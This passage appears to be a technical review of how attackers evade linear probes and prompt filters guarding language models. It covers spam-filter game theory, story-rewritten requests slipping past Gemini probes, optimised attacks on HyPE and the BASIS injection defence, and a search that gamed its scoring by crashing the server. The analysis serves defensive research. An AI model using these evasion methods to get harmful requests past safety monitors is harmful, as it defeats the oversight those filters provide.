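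Kramár and colleagues found that probes using softmax attention, which weights tokens by learned relevance, produced too many false alarms on long inputs. To fix this, they proposed using a hard maximum instead. Their MultiMax probe has several learned scoring directions, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results. They trained their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results, and tested for false alarms on long, ordinary traffic.

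### Spam filtering as a game

Spammers faced linear filters two decades before chatbot users did. A naive Bayes spam filter gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email. It then adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. The total is again w·x, where x has a one for each word that is present and a zero for each that is absent. Because the filter sums the weights instead of averaging them, padding a message with zero-weight words doesn't lower its score. The padding has to consist of words with negative weights, which are more typical of legitimate email.

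*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter's operator and a spammer. The operator gains utility from correct decisions and loses it from mistakes. The spammer gains utility when a spam message gets through and loses some for every change made to it. The spammer's best strategy is to find the set of changes whose weights close the gap to the threshold with the least loss of utility, and to make them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting the message through. Finding that set exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, but the paper gives a fast approximation.

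Dalvi and colleagues proved that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, in the special case where turning one message into another either takes one unit off the spammer's payoff or is impossible. Calculating the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has. They left the general case open and instead worked out a single exchange, in which the spammer makes the best move against an ordinary filter and the operator makes the best reply. For each message that looks legitimate, the new filter estimates how likely it is that the spammer disguised a spam message to produce it.

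On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94. After the spammer added up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages. The adjusted filter did less well when the spammer swapped words for synonyms, missing 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

The near-complete recovery depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, the spammer knows the original filter exactly, and the spammer plays the predicted strategy without suspecting that the operator has adjusted for it. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for further rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that spammers had used as padding became common in spam, so the next filter no longer treated them as signs of legitimate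 email. The spammers then dropped those words, which became useful again in the following round.

### How many queries a cheap evasion takes

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, can submit any others, and sees only whether the filter blocks them. The attacker seeks an allowed message for which the weighted sum of feature changes is only slightly above the minimum possible.

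For a linear filter with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker uses the two starting messages to find a point close to the boundary, then works out the relative weights by measuring how far each feature has to change there before the decision flips. With a cost of this form, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. In the two-number example with equal costs, that is the second number, which has to fall by 1.1 / 0.8 = 1.375.

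Features that can only be present or absent, such as words, are harder for the attacker. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works in every case. If every change counts equally, the attacker can still pass the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words, the median number of queries was 261,000 for a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 for a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. With the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the disguises required changes within 17% of the minimum, and none required over 50% more. These figures exclude runs that failed at the outset because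 the attacker could not find any word that flipped the decision (16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs).

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions of a linear filter are convex. If a filter blocks a prompt when any one of several linear scores is too high, only the allowed region is sure to be convex. A filter that uses the maximum score over windows is of this kind if the vectors of all the tokens are joined into one long vector. If a filter blocks a prompt only when all of several linear scores are too high, only the blocked region is sure to be convex.

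In the table, D is the number of features and L is the number of search steps needed to estimate the minimum cost. An attacker who knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 16 needs five steps to get within 10% of it.

| Filter | How the cost adds up | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, continuous features | Weighted sum of changes | Any chosen closeness to the minimum | Polynomial |
| Linear, present-or-absent features | Number of changes | At most twice the minimum | Polynomial |
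| Convex blocked region | Weighted sum of changes | Any chosen closeness | On the order of L + √L·D |
| Convex allowed region | Weighted sum of changes | Any chosen closeness, with high probability | On the order of D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| Convex blocked region | Straight-line distance | Any fixed closeness | At least exponential in D, in the worst case |

The first two rows are from Lowd and Meek, and the others are from Nelson and colleagues. The third needs few queries because the attacker can test all changes of a given distance at once. For a prompt with D features, the simplest version of the search queries 2D points, each of which moves a single feature the full distance up or down. If the filter blocks all of them, it also blocks every smaller change, because the blocked region is convex. With 4,096 features and five search steps, that is at most 40,960 queries.

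A polynomial number of queries can still be too many to make in practice. For 4,096 features, D⁵ is about 10¹⁸, which would take over 30,000 years at a million queries per second. That figure is for the method Nelson and colleagues used, and a faster one may exist. The last row gives a proven lower bound for every method, which exceeds 10²⁵⁵ queries for an attacker who would accept twice the minimum distance. But this bound applies to the filter in the family that is hardest to evade. A plain linear filter is far easier, because an attacker who has learned its weights can calculate the shortest move directly.

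These results all concern evasions that change the prompt nearly as little as possible. An attacker who accepts any prompt that works may need far fewer queries. GPT-5 was getting most of its attempts past the high-stakes probe within runs of 100 conversations.

### Which assumptions hold for prompts

The least realistic assumption is that the attacker can choose features freely. A spammer can change a single feature by adding a word, but adding a word to a chatbot prompt can change every number in its embedding, so an attacker cannot vary one number at a time. Lowd and Meek themselves called the assumption an idealisation. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker must submit legitimate objects, such as emails, and that finding an object with the desired features is generally difficult. An attacker can compute the embedding of each draft if the encoder is public, but can't see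 the activations used by a probe on a proprietary model.

The size of the embedding may protect the filter less than these obstacles suggest, because an attacker could treat a few dozen possible edits as the features and search for a combination that passes. If the edits had roughly additive effects on the score, the relevant D would be the number of edits rather than the embedding's 4,096 dimensions. How close the effects are to additive depends on the encoder, and none of the theorems covers this case.

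The second assumption is a known cost function. Counting changed words is a reasonable measure for spam, and a spammer can give more weight to the words that matter most, such as the link to the product. Changing a prompt can make the answer less useful to the attacker, and a weighted sum of changes to an embedding's entries does not measure that loss. Changing one word can make the answer useless, while a completely rewritten prompt can still get a useful one. The attacker often learns how much a change matters only by reading the answer.

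Some changes take an attacker almost no effort, including the neutral padding that defeats an averaging filter. The guarantees require that changing any feature takes some effort, and Nelson and colleagues noted that their search may not find a near-optimal result otherwise. This doesn't protect a defender, because an attacker who finds an effortless evasion doesn't need the guarantee.

The third assumption is that queries carry no penalty, since the theorems limit only their number. A spammer with a test account on the target's email service can query the filter with almost no penalty, but chatbot operators can suspend accounts that the filter flags repeatedly. The search methods are also conspicuous, as Nelson and colleagues conceded, because their queries start from the message the attacker wants to send.

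Spammers who can query a filter can get past it by adding far fewer words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words spammers had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, using the same Hotmail data with thresholds set to block 10% of legitimate email.

| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in public texts | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
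| First suitable words found by querying | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best words found by querying | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The attack without queries chose words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in a public archive of spam. Random dictionary words hurt the spammer's chances, probably because so much spam already contained them. Whether 60,000 queries are worth making depends on how often the attacker can use the result. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a list that would get ten million messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Someone who sells a reusable jailbreak can therefore justify more queries than someone who wants one answer from a chatbot.

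Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but attackers who could query it needed to add far fewer words to get a message past it. It relied on a few words with very large weights. Adding the strongest one moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to passing, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers had to add 60% to 100% more words.

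The theorems also require a fixed filter that always gives the same answer to the same message. Prompt filters usually meet this condition between updates. Lowd and Meek doubted that random errors would help a defender much, because an attacker can repeat queries and average out the noise. If the filter made more errors near the boundary, the attacker could infer from the inconsistent answers that the boundary was close.

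They had more success with retraining. They disguised the spam in a set of 5,000 messages and added up to 100 copies of the set to the original 500,000 messages to give it extra weight. Before retraining, disguises built from the best words cut the amount of spam the naive Bayes filter blocked by 87%, and the amount the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked undisguised spam before the attack, and they were no worse at catching ordinary spam.

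This is an early case of upweighting bypass examples, and the test was easy. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies based on performance on test data, and they took the disguises for the training set and the final test from the same word lists. They did not let the attacker query the retrained filter to compile a new list.

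## Whether a prompt can pass the filter and stay harmful

A spammer can disguise a message by adding words, and the message stays just as useful because its link is still there. Developers of concept-based prompt filters sometimes argue that their attackers are worse off. They reason that a prompt's embedding represents its meaning and that the filter gives high scores to harmful meanings. On this view, an attacker can lower the score only by changing the meaning, so a prompt that passes is no longer harmful.

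The conclusion is false if taken literally, because some prompts pass a filter and stay harmful. Llorente-Saguer's best direction let through about a fifth of undisguised harmful prompts when it blocked 1% of harmless ones. Neutral padding also gets a request past an averaging probe without changing the request. It could still be true that an attacker who rewords a blocked prompt until it passes usually removes most of what made it harmful. The attack success rate would then stay low even if attackers often evaded the filter. Testing this weaker claim requires measuring evasion and harm on the same prompts.

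### Evasion against similarity

HyPE is a filter for image generators and image search, and its designers attacked it with an adjustable balance between evasion and preserved meaning. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, fitted HyPE to harmless prompts alone, and it blocks any prompt that lies too far out. Its text encoder places embeddings on a hyperboloid, a curved surface, with harmful prompts generally further from the centre than harmless ones. Each embedding has an extra entry, x₀, which the other entries determine:

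x₀ = √(1/K + x₁² + … + x_n²)

Here K sets the curvature of the surface. The distance from the centre is

d = arccosh(√K · x₀) / √K

and HyPE blocks the prompt if d exceeds a radius R, the only number it learns. Since d grows with x₀, and x₀ grows with the length of the vector (x₁, …, x_n), the filter amounts to a threshold on that length. The vector's direction makes no difference.

On ViSU, a collection of paired safe and unsafe captions, HyPE caught 98% of the harmful prompts, and 98% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. Latent Guard caught 52% of the same harmful prompts.

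Maljkovic and colleagues then gave an attacker the encoder's weights and the radius. For each of 1,000 ViSU prompts, the attacker searched for a replacement that maximised

cos(replacement, original) − λ · max(0, d − R)

The first term is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The second is a penalty that applies only if the replacement lies outside the allowed region. At λ = 0 the attacker tries only to preserve the meaning, and a larger λ gives more weight to evasion. Each search ran for ten iterations.

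| λ | Harmful prompts HyPE caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 12% |

About two thirds of the replacements passed the filter at λ = 0.5, and nearly nine in ten passed at λ = 1. Maljkovic and colleagues still consider this result favourable to HyPE, because they found that the replacements that evaded it had lost much or all of their harmful intent. For example, one original prompt described naked people with blood on them. Its replacement at λ = 0 was a string of word fragments that still mentioned blood and bodies, while its replacement at λ = 1 mentioned neither. The images generated from such prompts also became milder as λ rose.

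This evidence is weak because it consists of selected examples. Maljkovic and colleagues did not score the harmfulness of the images across the 1,000 prompts, so the table doesn't show how many replacements still produced harmful images at each λ. At λ = 0.5, the published results are consistent with an attack success rate of zero, but also with one over 20%, which is what it would be if a third of the replacements that passed still produced a violent image.

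The attack's design also biases the result towards the defenders' conclusion. It measures preserved meaning with the same encoder that HyPE uses, whereas a real attacker cares about the picture. A rewording with a distant embedding might produce much the same picture, but this search would reject it as too dissimilar. The search also swaps individual tokens, which tends to produce gibberish, while a person or a language model would write a new sentence.

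The geometry also allows an embedding to pass the filter while staying similar to the original. With K = 1 and R = 2, an embedding whose ordinary entries are (3, 4) has x₀ = 5.10 and d = 2.31, so HyPE blocks the prompt. Halving the ordinary entries to (1.5, 2) gives x₀ = 2.69 and d = 1.65, which passes, and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, the attack's own measure of similarity, is still 0.9996. There may be no prompt with the shorter embedding, or any such prompt may be much milder, since the encoder tends to put harmful prompts further out. In either case, the trade-off in the table comes from how the encoder embeds real text, and perhaps also from stopping the search after ten iterations, so a better search could get better results at every λ.

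A second attack on HyPE appears to count against the claim that evasion destroys harm, because it paraphrases prompts, which is supposed to preserve their meaning. But again nobody checked whether the paraphrases still produced harmful images. Maljkovic and colleagues used a paraphrasing model built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and used the filter's answers to guide the wording. With the attack set to paraphrase 40% of each prompt, the share of harmful ViSU prompts that HyPE caught fell from 98% to 67%. At 60% it fell to 58%. The share of harmful prompts that passed the filter rose from 1% to between 27% and 32% on a second collection, and from 34% to between 51% and 65% on a third.

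### Stories that carry the same request

Kramár and colleagues did check this, in tests of filters for prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filters had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which look much like the everyday questions of people who defend networks. Experts wrote and labelled a set of plain attack requests. For a second set, Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreaks to these requests, for instance by appending a suffix. For a third set, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each plain request into a story.

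Rewriting a harmful request as a story could easily make it harmless, and the monitor should then let it through. Kramár and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the answers. The benchmark was the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if the prompt passed the monitor and the answer to the story was at least as harmful as the benchmark. An attack should therefore fail if the answer to the story lost the useful detail.

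The table gives the share of each harmful set that six filters missed and the share of harmless cybersecurity questions they blocked. Those questions are hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach happened.

| Filter | Plain requests missed | Public jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Harmless security questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
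| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Similar probe, highest single tokens | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.37% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 25.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |

The selected probe's results on public jailbreaks seem to support the defenders' argument. These attacks mostly add text around a request without changing its wording, so a probe that scores a prompt by its worst short stretch still detects the request. The averaging probe missed 70.48% of the same prompts, so the better design made a large difference.

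The selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks written as stories, only about five points fewer than the averaging probe. A story replaces the words of the request and spreads it over the plot, so there may be no short stretch that looks like an attack. The missed prompts pass the filter and get answers as harmful as before, an outcome that the defenders' argument rules out.

Language-model classifiers also missed many of the stories, so the problem is not limited to probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about a third of them, even though it had written them. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions for the classifiers, but none reduced both misses and false alarms compared with the original.

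The filters' miss rates differ partly because some filters block anything related to security more readily than others. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro both blocked 6.71% of harmless security questions, and missed 42.46% and 33.87% of the stories, respectively. The single-token probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blocked about twice as many of those questions, and missed 22.97% and 20.65% of the stories. Within each pair, the probe did only somewhat worse than the language model, which costs vastly more to run.

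The miss rates depend on the thresholds. For the probes, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors on separate data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. As a result, all six filters blocked about 1% of ordinary prompts or fewer. An operator willing to accept more false alarms could catch more stories.

A language model did the harm check, and it may sometimes have mistaken a dramatic story for useful instructions. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that labelling errors explain some of the misses across their data. On the other hand, all the filters faced the same stories, so an attacker who tailored stories to one filter might do better than these figures show.

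Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that this helps defenders little with the most capable models, which can follow a complicated disguise and still be able to do the task.

### Why rewriting again did not help much

The stories in the table are first drafts, but Kramár and colleagues began with a more elaborate attacker that had up to ten turns per request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the prompt had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful, and it could use that history to write the next version. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests.

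Ten tries will succeed more often than one even if the attacker learns nothing from feedback, so the baseline is the estimated success rate of ten fresh first drafts. For k independent drafts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of first drafts that succeeded for a given request. With 4 successes in 20, for example, ten drafts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Across all the requests combined, independent drafts did better than the attacker with feedback for every number of turns above one. The estimate slightly understates their advantage on average, because the formula's curve flattens as p rises and random error in p therefore lowers the result.

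Showing the attacker a few successes and failures from other runs tipped the comparison in favour of feedback, but only by a negligible margin. Improving the attacker's general instructions helped more. An automated search over those instructions raised the success rate of a single draft from 20% to 26%. (In early runs the search sometimes found a shortcut, which was to write prompts so long that they crashed the server. The scoring had counted a missing answer as a success.)

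GPT-5 gained far more from feedback when attacking the high-stakes probe than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on its task. This may be because GPT-5 could write about any high-stakes situation, so it could drop subjects that the probe detected and keep a style that worked, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to convey the same request every time. The difference may also come from the models themselves, since attackers vary a lot in how well they use feedback.

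The result means that operators may gain little by blocking attackers who repeatedly revise the same prompt. Attackers who send unrelated first drafts from different accounts do just as well, and their drafts are harder to connect.

### Harm or the words that go with it

The argument that a prompt stops being harmful once it is changed enough to pass the filter assumes that the filter's score tracks harm. In most training data, harmful prompts also tend to have distinctive wording, so a filter can do well on ordinary tests by detecting either the harm or the wording. A bland tone misled the high-stakes probe, which suggests that wording affects the score a good deal, and the Gemini results provide some further evidence.

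The selected probe missed 8.58% of the plain requests but only 2.41% of the prompts made by applying public jailbreaks to them. Adding a jailbreak doesn't make a request for help with a cyberattack more harmful, so part of the score comes from something other than the request. One explanation is that the extra text gives the probe more windows, any of which may happen to score high. The jailbreak text itself may also look suspicious. In either case, an attacker who writes in a natural style gives the probe less to detect.

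The filters also tend to block harmless prompts when the subject is sensitive. In a small collection of 182 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt, HyPE caught 93% of the harmful prompts, but only 68% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. It therefore blocked about 44% of the harmless ones. In one pair, the harmless version still described a woman in red lingerie but had her dancing with a man. The selected Gemini probe blocked 6.71% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts.

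Results from HyPE's companion tool, HyPS, suggest that a decision can depend on only a few words. HyPS identifies the words that contributed most to HyPE's decision to block a prompt, then deletes or replaces them. HyPE let through 85% of the ViSU prompts it had blocked when these words were deleted, and 65% when they were replaced with antonyms, or with a language model's suggestions where no antonym existed. If the deleted word is "naked" and the picture would have been of a naked person, that word was a good reason to block the prompt. But a prompt that describes the same picture without using the word might pass the filter.

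Maljkovic and colleagues also used HyPS to edit 3,702 unsafe captions, then searched for images with the edited versions. The top result was never safe with the original captions. With the edited ones it was safe about 49% of the time, so roughly half of the searches still led to an unsafe image after HyPS had edited the words that most influenced HyPE's decision. Some of those may be chance matches, because the collection mixed safe and unsafe images, but removing what the filter detected clearly did not always remove the harm.

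Some of the Gemini probes caught nearly all the stories, which shows that the activations hold information a filter could use. One missed only 3.94% of them, but it also blocked 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and 43.97% of long harmless documents, which makes it useless in practice. The probe that uses the peak of a moving average missed 14.15% of the stories and blocked 75.41% of the same harmless conversations. These probes appear to have learned to detect the subject of the stories without distinguishing harmful treatments of it from harmless ones.

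Gemini's harmful answers show that the model identified the request in each successful story. But the middle-layer activations that the probes take as input may still lack a direction that marks the request as harmful. A model can represent a request for a burglar's plan as part of the plot, and a direction learned from blunt requests may not respond to it. Adding harmful stories and matching harmless ones to the training set might shift the direction or produce a better one, but changing the filter in this way would not be evidence that the current filter's misses are harmless.

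### Optimising for evasion and harm at once

The attacker who wrote the Gemini stories did not use a probe's gradients. Two tests published in the summer of 2026 came closer to what a well-equipped attacker would do, because they combined evading the filter and succeeding against the protected model in a single objective.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), from June, assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector. The attacker searches for a suffix that minimises

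(1 − λ) · L_adv + λ · L_evasion

L_adv is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. L_evasion is a penalty designed for the detector under attack. Without this penalty, the search tends to produce odd text and unusual activations, which detectors catch easily. Attacks of this kind that included the penalty reduced existing detectors' catch rate for harmful prompts to nearly zero.

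The λ here works much as it does in the attack on HyPE, but the other term rewards a reaction from the protected model instead of closeness to an embedding. That makes the attack a fairer test of the defenders' claim, though an imperfect one, because a model can begin by agreeing and then give a useless answer. The work also presents a new detector, so its designers had a reason to look for weaknesses in the older ones.

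In the related field of prompt injection, an August test of the defence *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted the attacks that actually succeeded. BASIS measures how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside text. From these measurements, one linear probe estimates whether the text contains a planted instruction, and another estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS blocks the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so an attacker needs to bring only one score below its threshold.

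The model, Qwen3-8B, had to classify the sentiment of a text. The attackers could see the probe scores and optimised planted instructions to control the model while keeping one chosen probe's score low. Qin and colleagues tried a gradient-guided search and a genetic algorithm against each probe, with 50 attempts per combination of method and probe, and compared them with 500 ordinary attacks. The last column is the product of the two before it.

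| Attack | Model obeyed | BASIS missed, when the model obeyed | Obeyed and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 10% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Gradient search against the obedience probe | 90% | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Genetic algorithm against the obedience probe | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient search against the presence probe | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm against the presence probe | 98% | 0% | 0% |

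In the worst case, the success rate rose fortyfold, from 0.6% to 24%. Most of the increase came from the model following injected instructions nine times as often. The share of successful injections that the probes missed rose about 4.5-fold, so reporting only that share would have left out the larger part of the change.

The best evidence here for the defenders is that all three attacks controlled the model almost every time, but none got a single success past BASIS. This may be partly because the probes detect a shift of attention towards the outside text, and a planted instruction can take over only if the model attends to it. Evading a filter and still succeeding might be harder when the filter measures part of how an attack works than when it measures the subject of a prompt.

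But the gradient search got around this in 12 of its 50 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval around that 24% success rate runs from about 14% to 37%, and no successes in 50 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The test also covered only one model, one task and one set of developer's instructions. The figures don't apply directly to prompt filters, because a planted instruction that makes a model misreport the sentiment of a review is simpler to convey than a detailed harmful request.

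*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* includes a theoretical argument relevant to filters such as HyPE. If a filter intervenes only when an activation at one layer falls outside a harmless region, it cannot detect an attack that puts the activation inside that region. This follows almost directly from the definition of such a filter. The argument doesn't show how often a prompt can land there and still work as an attack, which is what the defenders dispute. The paper's experiments can't answer that question either, because its author, Subhadip Mitra, later found errors in the evaluation code and wrote that they leave the empirical results unsupported. Those results include the 21-candidate search against a probe on a Llama model, so its success rate is no longer evidence about how well probes withstand attackers who can see their scores.

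### When the filter understands less than the model

An embedding can represent a prompt's meaning only as far as the encoder can interpret the prompt. Many filters use small encoders or small language models because they have to check every prompt with little compute. The protected model is usually much larger, and it may be able to interpret languages, codes or roundabout descriptions that the filter cannot.

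Suppose that an attacker writes in a form that the model can decode and the filter cannot. Harmful and harmless prompts in that form then look alike to the filter, and it must block about the same share of each:

P(blocked | harmful, encoded) ≈ P(blocked | harmless, encoded)

If a filter can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones written in the same form, it has to block about 90% of the harmless ones to catch 90% of the harmful ones. Whether the operator can accept that depends on how common the form is. If one harmless prompt in a thousand uses an obscure encoding, blocking every prompt that uses it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. Blocking all fiction or all computer code would stop far too many harmless prompts, so an attacker does better to hide a request in a common form.

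A small filter may fail in this way even if it generates responses to the prompt before classifying it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a safeguard that has a tiny draft model respond to the prompt first and treats unsafe responses as a warning. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could optimise a prompt to draw a harmful answer from the main model while the draft model's answers stay safe. Such a prompt can remain just as harmful with the main model, as long as it exploits an ability that the draft model lacks or some other difference between the two.

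Making the draft model larger would narrow the difference between it and the protected model, but give up the savings that justified using it. Upgrading the protected model without changing the filter would presumably widen the difference. A developer who measures how often attacks pass the filter and still work therefore needs to repeat the measurement with each new protected model, even if the filter has not changed.

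Probes avoid part of this problem because they use the protected model's own activations, so anything the model has decoded by the chosen layer may be available to them. Kramár and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which probes withstood attacks written in cipher better than language-model classifiers did. But their own probes use only the prompt and a single layer from the middle of the model. If the model finishes decoding a request in later layers or while writing its answer, the probe makes its decision before the meaning is available.

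Giving the filter the same abilities as the model doesn't remove the problem either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified prompts meant for itself, it still missed 20.65% of the stories.

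## What upweighting a bypass example does to the direction

Adding ten bypass examples to a training set of thousands may make little difference to a filter, so developers often upweight them, multiplying each one's contribution to training by a factor above one. The effect on a linear filter depends mainly on how the developer fits w and on whether a straight boundary can separate all the training examples.

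### Weighted averages and weighted losses

Let c_i be the weight on example i, with c_i = 1 for an ordinary example. In a difference between means, the harmful average becomes

μ_H = (c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n) / (c₁ + … + c_n)

and w still points from the harmless average to the harmful one. A weight of 9 has the same effect as nine copies of the example. Lowd and Meek upweighted their disguised spam by copying it in this way.

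Logistic regression minimises a weighted sum of losses:

L = −Σ c_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

Giving example i a weight c_i multiplies its pull on w, from y_i − p_i to c_i(y_i − p_i). With a weight of 9, a bypass example (y = 1) at p = 0.1 has a pull of 8.1 instead of 0.9. Once training raises p to 0.9, the weighted pull falls to 0.9.

Example weights can rotate w, which changes how prompts rank, or move the cut-off, which blocks more or fewer prompts without changing their ranking. Extra weight on the whole harmful class mainly moves the cut-off. If a share q of the training prompts with a given embedding are harmful and every harmful example gets weight c, the weighted share is cq / (cq + 1 − q), and the log-odds of harm rise by log c. The rise is the same for every embedding, so if a linear formula fitted the log-odds before, it still fits with the same w and with b larger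 by log c. A weight of 9 adds 2.2 to b. An operator who then resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1% cancels the change. If the direction is a difference between class means, weighting the whole class has no effect, because the weight cancels out of the average.

Upweighting only the bypasses changes the mix of prompts within the harmful class, so it also rotates the direction w. Kramár and colleagues placed a tenfold penalty on false alarms, but this did not rotate w because they used the penalty only to choose a threshold.

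### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has two entries and ordinary harmless prompts centre on (0, 0). The harmful training examples are 90 ordinary attacks centred on (4, 0) and 10 bypasses centred on (0, 2). The training set contains no hard negatives, which centre on (0, 1.5). Every group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each axis.

The developer fits w by a difference between means and gives each bypass the weight c. The weighted harmful average is

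(360 / (90 + 10c), 20c / (90 + 10c))

At c = 9 this is (2, 1). Since the harmless average is (0, 0), the direction is (2, 1) divided by its length, 2.236, or (0.894, 0.447).

The developer then sets the threshold so that the filter blocks 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The scores of these prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 along any direction of length one, and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold is therefore 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.163 for every choice of c, so all the differences in the table come from the rotation of the direction.

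| Weight on each bypass | Direction | Ordinary attacks caught | Bypasses caught | Hard negatives blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.998, 0.055) | Nearly 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 9 | (0.894, 0.447) | Nearly 100% | 30% | 16% |
| 27 | (0.555, 0.832) | 98% | 84% | 57% |

At c = 9, for example, the average bypass scores 2 × 0.447 = 0.894. The threshold is 0.54 standard deviations higher, so 30% of bypasses exceed it.

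Rotating the direction lets the filter catch more bypasses without blocking many more harmless prompts, which lowering the threshold can't do. If the developer kept the unweighted direction and lowered the threshold until the filter caught 84% of bypasses, it would also block 78% of ordinary harmless prompts. With a weight of 27, it still blocks only 1% of them.

Upweighting the bypass example makes the filter block more hard negatives, which the 1% false positive rate doesn't reflect because the developer measured it on ordinary prompts. If hard negatives made up 2% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1.0% at a weight of 1 to 2.1% at a weight of 27. A different weight can't avoid the problem, because the centres of the bypasses and the hard negatives are only one standard deviation apart. Any linear filter that catches 84% of the bypasses must therefore block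 at least about half of the hard negatives. The developer needs an embedding that separates the two groups better.

The filter's safety margin on ordinary attacks also shrinks, although the filter still catches 98% of them. Their centre is 2.83 beyond the boundary at a weight of 1, but only 1.06 beyond it at a weight of 27. An attacker who starts from one of these attacks therefore has to move its embedding less than half as far to get it through.

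A third axis can be added along which the harmless prompts and the training attacks have the same mean. The difference between means is then zero along that axis for every c. If an attacker finds a harmful prompt that differs from harmless ones only along this axis, the filter catches it 1% of the time, as often as it blocks an ordinary harmless prompt. Neither the weight nor the distance along the axis changes this rate. Upweighting strengthens the filter against attacks that resemble the collected bypasses, but not against this one.

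### Fewer effective examples

The table assumes that the developer knows the centre of each group exactly. In practice the weighted average of 100 examples contains some random error, and heavy weights on a few of them make it worse. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σc_i)² / Σc_i²

A plain average of n independent examples has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of one example. A weighted average has a variance of σ²/n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. In the worked example, the effective size of the harmful set falls from 100 at a weight of 1 to 36 at a weight of 9 and 17.6 at a weight of 27. As the weight grows further, it approaches 10, the number of bypasses.

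The loss of precision hardly matters with two axes, because the error at a weight of 27 is about 0.5 / √17.6 = 0.12 along each axis, while the weighted average is at (1, 1.5). But if the embedding had 4,096 entries with the same independent spread in each, the combined error would have length 0.12 × 64 ≈ 7.6. The true distance between the two class averages is only 1.8, so the fitted direction would be mostly noise.

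A filter with that direction would catch about 6% of new bypasses and 10% of ordinary attacks. It would still catch nearly all of the ten bypasses in the training set, because w includes each one's random error. Even at a weight of 1, the filter would catch about 98% of the training bypasses but only 2% of new ones. A developer who tested the retrained filter only on its training prompts would wrongly conclude that the retraining had worked.

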